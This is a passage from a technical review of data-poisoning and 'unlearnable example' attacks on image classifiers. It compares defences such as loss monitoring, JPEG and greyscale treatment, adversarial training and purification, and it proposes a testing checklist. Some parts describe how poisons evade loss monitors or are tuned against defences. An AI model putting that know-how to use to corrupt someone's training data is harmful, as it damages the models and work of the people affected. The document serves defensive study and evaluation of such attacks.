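Checking each sample's loss is well suited to finding mislabelled samples. Suppose a model assigns a picture of a 5 a probability of 0.97 of being a 5 and 0.001 of being a 6. The loss is 0.03 if the picture is labelled 5 and 6.9 if it is labelled 6. On MNIST, Yang's team found that every sample with a false label had a clearly higher loss than any normal sample, even when the false samples were random noise.

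The paper calls its detector preliminary and reports this gap only for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, its LeNet misclassified 29% of clean test images before any attack, so many ordinary images would probably trigger warnings too, narrowing or eliminating the gap.

The detector also lets suspicious samples into training. The single poison that cut MNIST accuracy to 16.59% would trigger only one warning. More warnings would soon follow because the damaged model also has a high loss on normal digits, but by then the defender would have to restore an earlier copy of the weights.

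pGAN's poisons can pass a filter that looks for unusual images, but a loss monitor might still catch them, since pGAN's generator seeks a high loss on its poisons.

A monitor that flags high-loss samples would miss error-minimising perturbations. ShortcutGen and FUSE keep the correct labels and train their generators to lower the loss, so their images look like unusually easy training samples. Error-maximising noise raises the loss of a model already trained on clean images. But someone training from scratch on a fully perturbed dataset has no such model, and the new model soon fits the noise.

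The accuracy check could still reveal the problem if the validation images are clean. But many trainers hold out part of their collected data for validation. Those images would carry the same noise, so the model would appear to work well.

### Looking for a linear pattern

A trainer can also test a whole dataset without any clean images. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, fitted logistic regression, a linear classifier, to perturbed CIFAR-10 images. It correctly classified 98.99% of its own training images when they came from DeepConfuse and 99.98% when they carried error-minimising noise, compared with 48.04% on clean data. A linear model should not be able to fit real photographs that well, so the high score shows that noise was added.

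The test missed autoregressive noise, which scored 48.75%, almost the same as clean data. It would also be of little use on a dataset with only a few perturbed images, because they would hardly change the overall score.

The linear model's weights also help to remove the noise. If v is a direction of length 1 that predicts the labels suspiciously well, orthogonal projection deletes it from every image:

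x ← x − (v · x) v

In the two-input model used earlier to explain shortcuts, the noise was a spare pixel set to 0.1 × y, where y is the label. The direction v points along that pixel, so the projection sets the pixel to 0 in every image, and the model has to learn from the object again.

Zhu and colleagues found that this defence raised accuracy on GUE's images from 12.04% to 86.96%, close to the 88.82% for clean images treated in the same way. It worked less well on error-minimising noise (71.70%) and hardly at all on MI-UE (19.29%).

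### Filtering and compressing the images

Low-pass filtering removes an image's high frequencies. A simple version replaces neighbouring pixels with their average. If noise adds 8 to one pixel and subtracts 8 from the next, averaging the two pixels cancels the noise, while a smooth patch of sky barely changes.

The filter that Cai and colleagues used raised accuracy from 13.25% to 41.97% on GUE's images, but only to 10.13% on FUSE's. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.66% to 90.41%.

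JPEG compression works similarly. It represents each small block of an image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for fine patterns. With a rounding step of 40, a noise pattern of strength 15 becomes 0, while a pattern of strength 200 from the picture itself stays at 200.

Converting images to greyscale removes noise that depends on colour. With the usual weights for the three colour channels, raising a pixel's red value by 8 and lowering its blue value by 8 changes its grey value by only about 1.5.

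*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) showed that simple treatments such as greyscale conversion and JPEG compression work against 12 perturbation methods, restoring CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average. The best treatment depends on how the attacker trained the surrogate. Greyscale removes the broad colour patterns that surrogates with little training tend to produce, while JPEG removes the fine patterns that fully trained ones tend to produce.

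An independent benchmark by Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *APBench*, fits this explanation. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Treatment before training | DeepConfuse | Error-minimising noise | Error-maximising noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.19% | 20.78% | 6.27% |
| Gaussian blur | 16.10% | 14.71% | 7.88% |
| Greyscale | 85.55% | 92.03% | 11.01% |
| JPEG | 83.57% | 80.72% | 84.08% |

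Blurring did almost nothing against DeepConfuse, so not all generated noise depends on fine detail in the way that GUE's seems to.

In Zhu's tests, the compression defence from *Image Shortcut Squeezing* removed essentially all of GUE's effect, but the compression itself lowered accuracy. A model trained on compressed GUE images reached 83.10%, compared with 82.71% for clean images compressed in the same way and 94.45% for uncompressed clean images.

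FUSE is harder to remove, but strong compression still weakens it considerably. Cai's team combined JPEG compression with the low-pass filter and varied the JPEG quality setting, where a lower number means coarser rounding.

| JPEG quality | Clean images | Error-minimising noise | GUE | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87.90% | 25.48% | 43.38% | 10.98% |
| 50 | 86.09% | 69.07% | 71.26% | 25.41% |
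| 20 | 84.40% | 80.30% | 78.24% | 35.16% |
| 10 | 82.24% | 81.93% | 78.88% | 54.56% |

The FUSE paper describes the accuracy of models trained on its poisons as near random guessing across a wide range of compression qualities, but on CIFAR-10 this holds only for light compression. At quality 10, the trainer recovers more than half of the lost accuracy. FUSE was more effective on 100 ImageNet classes, where the same compression left accuracy at 5.70%, compared with 54.60% for clean images.

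### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a model learn from the worst nearby version of each image. For each batch, the training program first searches for small changes μ that raise the loss, then updates the weights on the changed images. With x′ for a perturbed image and r for the largest change allowed to a pixel, the objective is

choose w to minimise Σ max L(x′ + μ, w), with no pixel of μ larger than r

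If r is at least as large as the perturbation bound ε, one of the allowed changes subtracts the noise and restores the clean image. The worst loss over the allowed changes is therefore at least as high as the loss on the clean image, so training that lowers the worst loss also lowers an upper bound on the clean loss.

In the two-input model, a radius of r = 0.1 lets the program set the spare pixel back to 0, so a model that relies on that pixel does no better than one that always outputs 0. With r = 0.05, half of the signal always remains, and the model can still use it.

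In tests by Liu and colleagues, adversarial training left accuracy on GUE's images at 22.55% with a radius of 2/255 but restored it to 76.96% with 4/255. Zhu's team tested larger radii too:

| Radius | Clean images | GUE | Error-minimising noise | Error-maximising noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 91.95% | 17.66% | 52.81% | 22.48% |
| 4/255 | 89.77% | 71.21% | 84.29% | 88.14% |
| 6/255 | 87.54% | 86.54% | 85.42% | 85.48% |
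| 8/255 | 85.10% | 84.37% | 84.57% | 82.70% |

With adversarial training at a radius of 6/255, accuracy on GUE's images is within a percentage point of the clean result, so a trainer doesn't need the full radius of 8/255, which lowers accuracy even on clean data. The main drawback is computing time. With ten search steps per batch, as in Liu's tests, adversarial training needs about eleven times as many gradients as ordinary training.

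An attacker can prepare for adversarial training by using it on the surrogate model. Liu's team trained a version of GUE this way, with a radius of 4/255. A victim using the same radius reached 52.79% accuracy, compared with 76.96% under ordinary GUE. REM, which optimises noise for each image against adversarial training, lowered accuracy further at that radius, to 44.91%. At 2/255, however, accuracy was 30.90% under REM and 21.19% under the new version of GUE. This preparation has limits, since REM had little effect in Zhu's tests once the radius reached 6/255.

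Cai's team reports a much more surprising result for FUSE, an accuracy of 10.80% after adversarial training. Their clean model reached 84.99% with this defence, almost exactly what Zhu's team measured at 8/255, so Cai's team probably used a radius about as large as FUSE's perturbation bound. At that radius, whenever the model misclassifies a clean training image, adversarial training can turn the perturbed version into that clean image and expose the error. A model that gets nearly 90% of clean images wrong should therefore do just as badly on its own training task. Either the training failed in a way a trainer would notice, or its search for harmful changes missed the ones that mattered. The figure needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

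UEraser applies a similar idea with stronger edits. It makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. A high loss suggests that the edit has damaged the noise, so the model has to use what remains of the picture. In Qin's benchmark, the full version raised accuracy on DeepConfuse's images to 92.17%. More common edits, such as erasing part of an image or blending two, don't select for high loss and left accuracy at 25% or less.

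### Rebuilding the images

Purification uses another network to rebuild each image without the perturbation. AVATAR adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Because that model is trained to produce natural-looking images, it tends to restore a plausible bird or ship without the perturbation. D-VAE passes the image through an autoencoder that limits how much information its compressed code can hold, so the main features of the picture are kept while much of the small perturbation is lost.

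In Zhu's tests, AVATAR raised accuracy on GUE's images to 86.63% and D-VAE raised it to 90.58%. The same treatments gave 89.15% and 93.29% on clean images, so after either treatment GUE lowered accuracy by only about 3 points.

Purification restores accuracy well but is harder to use on a large scale because, according to Wang and colleagues, it relies on complex networks and needs additional data. AVATAR, for example, requires a diffusion model already trained on suitable images.

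FUSE again appears to be an exception. Cai's team measured 12.23% after D-VAE and 10.50% after orthogonal projection. A third defence, AN-SDA, did slightly better, at 25.07%. D-VAE may fail because FUSE also puts noise into the broad, low-frequency features that an autoencoder tends to keep.

The comparison with other methods is less certain because Cai's D-VAE figures for clean images and error-minimising noise may come from an earlier publication rather than from the same experiment as FUSE's. They match Zhu's figures to the second decimal place.

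### Stopping early

Some victims learn to recognise objects before they come to depend on the noise. A trainer with clean validation images can measure accuracy after each pass over the data and keep the best model. Van Vlijmen and colleagues recorded when ResNet-18 reached its highest accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Noise | Highest accuracy | Reached after pass |
|---|---|---|
| ShortcutGen, basic | 60.96% | 4 |
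| Error-maximising | 50.52% | 2 |
| ShortcutGen, with augmentation | 39.19% | 36 |
| DeepConfuse | 32.55% | 1 |
| Error-minimising | 24.3% | 28 |

Early stopping works best against the basic version of ShortcutGen, but even then the network reaches only 61% accuracy, far below the 94% it reaches on clean data. Early stopping is therefore a weak defence on its own.

Stopping training early would help even less against GUE, which showed no early peak in accuracy in Liu's tests. Cai's team found that FUSE kept accuracy near 10% from the first pass through the training data onwards, even after low-pass filtering.

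### Generators compared with direct optimisation

A trainer can try several defences and keep the best model, so the most useful measure is the highest accuracy that any defence achieves. The table gives this accuracy for two generators and, from the same tests, for methods that optimise each image separately.

| Tested by | Noise | How it was made | Best defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
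| Qin and colleagues | DeepConfuse | generator | UEraser | 92.17% |
| Qin and colleagues | Error-minimising | direct optimisation | UEraser | 93.61% |
| Qin and colleagues | Error-maximising | direct optimisation | AVATAR | 87.75% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GUE | generator | D-VAE | 90.58% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Error-minimising | direct optimisation | D-VAE | 91.42% |
| Zhu and colleagues | MI-UE | direct optimisation | AVATAR | 86.18% |

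Noise from both generators was slightly harder to counter than error-minimising noise and somewhat easier to counter than noise from the other directly optimised method in the same test. These results give no reason to think that using a generator makes noise easier to remove. The objective and the surrogate model seem to matter more.

The ranking can change when a trainer uses only one defence. After orthogonal projection, accuracy was 15 points higher on GUE's images than on those with error-minimising noise, but after UEraser it was 6 points lower. A protector who tests noise against a single defence could therefore misjudge how strong the noise is.

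Trainers need a small set of clean images to choose between defences. With 1,000 images, a measured accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is small enough to tell a defence that works from one that doesn't.

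## How should claims about speed and damage be tested?

Many of the conflicting figures in earlier sections come from differences between tests, such as how long the victim model trained or which graphics card ran the attack. Lu and colleagues proposed a procedure for injection attacks that removes most of these differences. With a few additions, it also works for generators and perturbed datasets.

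### The basic procedure

The test of Lu and colleagues has three stages:

1. **Pretrain.** Train the victim on clean data until it converges, and record its test accuracy, acc₁. If the attack uses a generator, train it to reproduce clean images.
2. **Attack.** Make the poisons, using the full training set and a fixed poisoning fraction.
3. **Test.** Train a new victim from scratch on the clean data and the poisons, with the same settings as in stage 1, and record acc₂.

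The damage is acc₁ − acc₂, where acc₁ is the accuracy of a network trained on clean data and acc₂ is the accuracy of one trained on data that includes the poisons. Both networks need the same training settings because a network that trains for fewer steps may underfit, which would lower its accuracy even without poisons. Training from scratch shows whether the damage persists through a full training run.

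The attack should not use the test images. Lu and colleagues set aside 30% of the training images for the attacker to optimise against, and used the 10,000 test images only to measure accuracy. Yang and colleagues reported the lowest accuracy the victim model reached during the attack. This exaggerates the damage, because the lowest of many noisy measurements is partly due to chance.

### Why the full training set matters

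The attacks that Lu and colleagues reviewed used training sets of 100 to 60,000 images. A small set makes an attack look stronger, since damage at a fixed poisoning fraction tends to shrink as the training set grows. This is probably because a few hundred images don't determine the model's weights well, so the poisons can move them further.

Testing on a small training set also understates the running time of any attack that makes poisons one by one. At a 3% poisoning rate, a training set of 1,000 images needs 30 poisons, while the 42,000 MNIST images that Lu and colleagues trained on need 1,260. Back-gradient optimisation ran for 239 hours against the three-layer network, and at that rate it would make 30 poisons in under six hours. Much of TGDA's speed advantage would therefore not show up in a small test.

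### Measuring speed

The total time should include training the generator, since that training time determines how many images the generator must process before it saves time overall. Lu and colleagues timed only the attack stage, reasoning that pretraining and testing take the same time for every method. That is true for the victim model, but label flipping and back-gradient optimisation have no generator to pretrain.

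Testers should run both methods on the same type of GPU and multiply the hours by the number of GPUs. Lu and colleagues used a cluster with two types of GPU, the T4 and the P100, and split TGDA's CIFAR-10 runs across eight GPUs. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a cleaner comparison that used the same settings throughout. Error-maximising noise took about half an hour to make, while the neural tangent generalization attack (NTGA), which optimises noise against a mathematical approximation of very wide networks, took 5.2 hours.

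In a speed comparison, the slower method should use automatic differentiation, which the 2017 baseline did not. The most informative baseline uses the same objective, surrogate and gradient calculation as the generator, but updates the pixels directly instead of the generator's weights. Any remaining difference in time then comes from the generator.

Attack times are comparable only at equal damage, as the 2017 results showed. Against ResNet-18, for example, TGDA took longer than MetaPoison but did more damage. It may have matched MetaPoison's damage in less time than MetaPoison took, but the final figures are not enough to tell. A tester could save the poisons at several points during each attack, train a new victim on each saved set and plot the victims' accuracy against attack time. This retraining takes a lot of computing, but it is part of the test, so it does not count towards the attack's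 time.

### Reporting the damage

Papers should give the accuracy before and after the attack, because a single figure for the damage is easy to misread. Ramirez and colleagues' survey lists the "accuracy degradation" on MNIST as 91.1% for Yang's direct gradient method and 83.4% for the generator. They calculated these figures by subtracting the remaining accuracy from 100% instead of from the clean accuracy. The true drops were 87.98 and 80.23 percentage points.

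Counting the victim's original error as damage overstates the attack's effect. The overstatement is only 3.18 points on MNIST, but LeNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.20% before poisoning, so the same mistake there would raise the generator's largest reported drop from 50.46 points to 79.26.

Relative figures have a similar problem because they don't show, alone, how many more images the model got wrong. The survey also describes a label-flipping attack that raised a classifier's error by a factor of six, and another attack, TensorClog, that raised test error by 272%.

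### Final and peak accuracy

Because a trainer can stop early, the highest accuracy during training matters as well as the final one. The two measures can rank attacks in opposite orders. Van Vlijmen and colleagues tested DeepConfuse and the combined version of ShortcutGen on five CIFAR-10 victims:

| Victim model | DeepConfuse, final | ShortcutGen, final | DeepConfuse, peak | ShortcutGen, peak |
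|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13.34% | 6.42% | 32.55% | 41.02% |
| VGG-11 | 15.94% | 9.91% | 24.25% | 30.83% |
| Small convolutional network | 16.66% | 13.58% | 24.19% | 46.54% |
| MobileNetV2 | 15.40% | 10.95% | 38.05% | 43.18% |
| WideResNet | 13.20% | 5.87% | 18.94% | 38.26% |

ShortcutGen does more damage than DeepConfuse to all five victims by final accuracy, but the ranking reverses for all five by peak accuracy. A paper that reported only one of these measures could name either attack as the stronger, depending on the measure it chose.

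### Repeated runs

Small differences in accuracy should be tested over several runs with different random seeds. Back-gradient optimisation lowered the accuracy of the MNIST convolutional network by 0.09 points, or nine images out of 10,000, and a different seed could easily change that many predictions. Lu and colleagues ran TGDA three times and found spreads of 0.01 to 0.09 points, but they give single figures without spreads for the older attacks on MNIST.

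Results on fully perturbed datasets vary more. Over five runs, ResNet-18's final accuracy was 10.45 ± 2.49% with the basic version of ShortcutGen and 13.34 ± 1.05% with DeepConfuse. If these spreads are standard deviations, the 2.89-point gap has a standard error of about 1.2, so ShortcutGen's lead is probably real but could be much smaller. Generator training is also random, so testers should retrain both the generator and the victim model.

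### Unfamiliar victims

An attack should also be tested on models unlike its surrogate. Lu and colleagues found that TGDA's poisons lowered the three-layer MNIST network's accuracy by 1.50 points when the attacker used that same network as the surrogate. Poisons made against a convolutional network lowered it by 1.47 points, but those made against logistic regression lowered it by only 0.12 points.

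The victims should include more than one pretrained network. Li and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained networks on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, after adding GUE's noise to the images. VGG-11 reached only 32.14% accuracy, but ResNet-50 reached 91.74%, close to its 92.09% on clean images. A test on VGG-11 alone would have suggested that the protection worked well.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest a stricter test in which the poisoned data is uploaded to a commercial service that trains a model without revealing its architecture. MetaPoison's developers tested their attack this way on Google's AutoML.

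### Leaving out the poisoned samples

When only part of a dataset is perturbed, the victim has fewer clean images to learn from, which lowers its accuracy even if the perturbed images do no harm themselves. A removal baseline separates the two effects by training another victim on the clean part alone. Injection attacks don't need this extra run because their clean part is the original dataset, so acc₁ is already the removal baseline.

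Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, ran this comparison for a method that does not use a generator. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could reach on a given kind of data:

Bayes error = average over x of (1 − the highest p(c | x) for any class c)

If 70% of the images that look a certain way are cats and 30% are dogs, even the best classifier is wrong about 30% of them. The method estimates these probabilities from the labels of similar images, then changes each pixel by at most 8/255 to raise the estimated error. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 5.65% to 24.53%. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy and includes Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise for comparison.

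| Training data | Bayes-error method | Error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|
| All images clean | 95.12% | 95.12% |
| All images perturbed | 28.12% | 20.50% |
| Half clean, half perturbed | 69.68% | 92.51% |
| Clean half alone | 91.16% | 91.16% |

Removing half of the clean images lowers accuracy by 3.96 points. Adding the images perturbed by the Bayes-error method lowers it by another 21.48 points, so those images themselves do harm. Adding the images with error-minimising noise instead raises accuracy by 1.35 points, so the victim model still learned a little from them. The Bayes-error method is by far the stronger attack when half of the images are clean, although it is the weaker one when every image is perturbed.

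The difference probably arises because the Bayes-error method makes images of different classes resemble each other, so the victim model learns to confuse the objects themselves. The method does not rely on a shortcut that clean images lack.

This result is unusual and needs an independent test. Zhang and colleagues prove that their procedure does not lower the estimated Bayes error, but this does not guarantee a drop in test accuracy. In most other studies, a small amount of clean data restores most of the accuracy. Liu and colleagues write that error-minimising and error-maximising noise fail when about 10% of the training data is clean. Lu and colleagues adapted TGDA's generator to perturb existing images without limiting the size of the changes. ResNet-18 reached 16.65% accuracy when all the images were perturbed, but 85.77% when a fifth were clean.

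Liu and colleagues address this problem by running new images through GUE's generator as they arrive. That works for images the owner controls, but not for clean images that a trainer collects elsewhere. A paper on a generator should therefore report accuracy at several mixtures of clean and poisoned images, each with its removal baseline, which is the accuracy from training on the clean part alone. An attacker succeeds only if the mixture gives lower accuracy than this baseline, whereas someone protecting their own images may be satisfied if the two are equal.

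### When two papers disagree

Even the same attack on the same dataset can produce very different figures. Van Vlijmen's team and Liu's team both trained ResNet-18 on fully perturbed CIFAR-10 images:

| | van Vlijmen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ShortcutGen | 10.45% (without augmentation) | 24.42% (version not stated) |
| DeepConfuse | 13.34% | 22.74% |
| Clean data | 94.09% | 92.36% |
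| Passes over the training data | 60 | 100 |
| Runs | 5 | not stated |

The two papers also disagree about which attack is stronger. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because the gap for DeepConfuse is about nine times the spread that van Vlijmen's team measured. Several differences in set-up could:

- **Version of the attack.** The version of ShortcutGen with augmentation left accuracy at 36.04%, so Liu's 24.42% lies between the two basic versions.
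- **Training settings.** Liu's team started with a learning rate of 0.01 and divided it by ten after 75 and 90 passes. Van Vlijmen's team may have used other values, and the difference in clean accuracy suggests that the two set-ups were not equivalent.
- **Image augmentation.** Random cropping and flipping disturb ShortcutGen's pattern, so a change in how the victim uses them could alter the result.
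- **Code.** Van Vlijmen's team trained DeepConfuse with its original code and settings. Liu's team may have used a different implementation.

The number of training passes alone is a less likely cause. In van Vlijmen's tests, accuracy with both attacks peaked early and ended far lower, so there is little reason to expect longer training to raise it.

Sharing the poisoned images would narrow down the cause of the difference. If Liu's team trained its victim model on the exact images from van Vlijmen's experiment and still measured 24%, the difference would have to come from the victim's training. If the figure fell to about 10%, the difference would come from how each team made the poisons.

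Hapuarachchi and Xiong found similar reversals in their 2026 review of NTGA. Its developers reported that NTGA did more damage than DeepConfuse when the attacker did not know the victim model, but later tests found DeepConfuse stronger. Published results also conflict on whether error-maximising noise does more damage than NTGA. In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's own comparison on CIFAR-10, a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 40.21% accuracy with DeepConfuse, 55.32% with NTGA and 76.56% with error-maximising noise. Pretraining weakens some kinds of noise more than others, so the order may differ for victims trained from scratch.

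APBench, the benchmark by Qin and colleagues, has been recommended because it runs many attacks in one coding environment. Shared code removes accidental differences, but researchers still have to report which victim models and settings they chose.

### A checklist

A paper that claims a generator is fast or strong should:

- use the full training set, and keep the test images out of the attack;
- train the victim from scratch with identical settings, with and without the poisons;
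- give generator training time and generation time separately, on named hardware;
- compare against direct optimisation with automatic differentiation, at equal damage;
- report clean, final and peak accuracy, with the spread over several seeds;
- include victims with unfamiliar architectures and pretrained weights;
- test several mixtures of clean and perturbed data, each against the clean part alone;
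- reproduce a published result for each rival attack before changing the set-up;
- release the code and the poisoned images.
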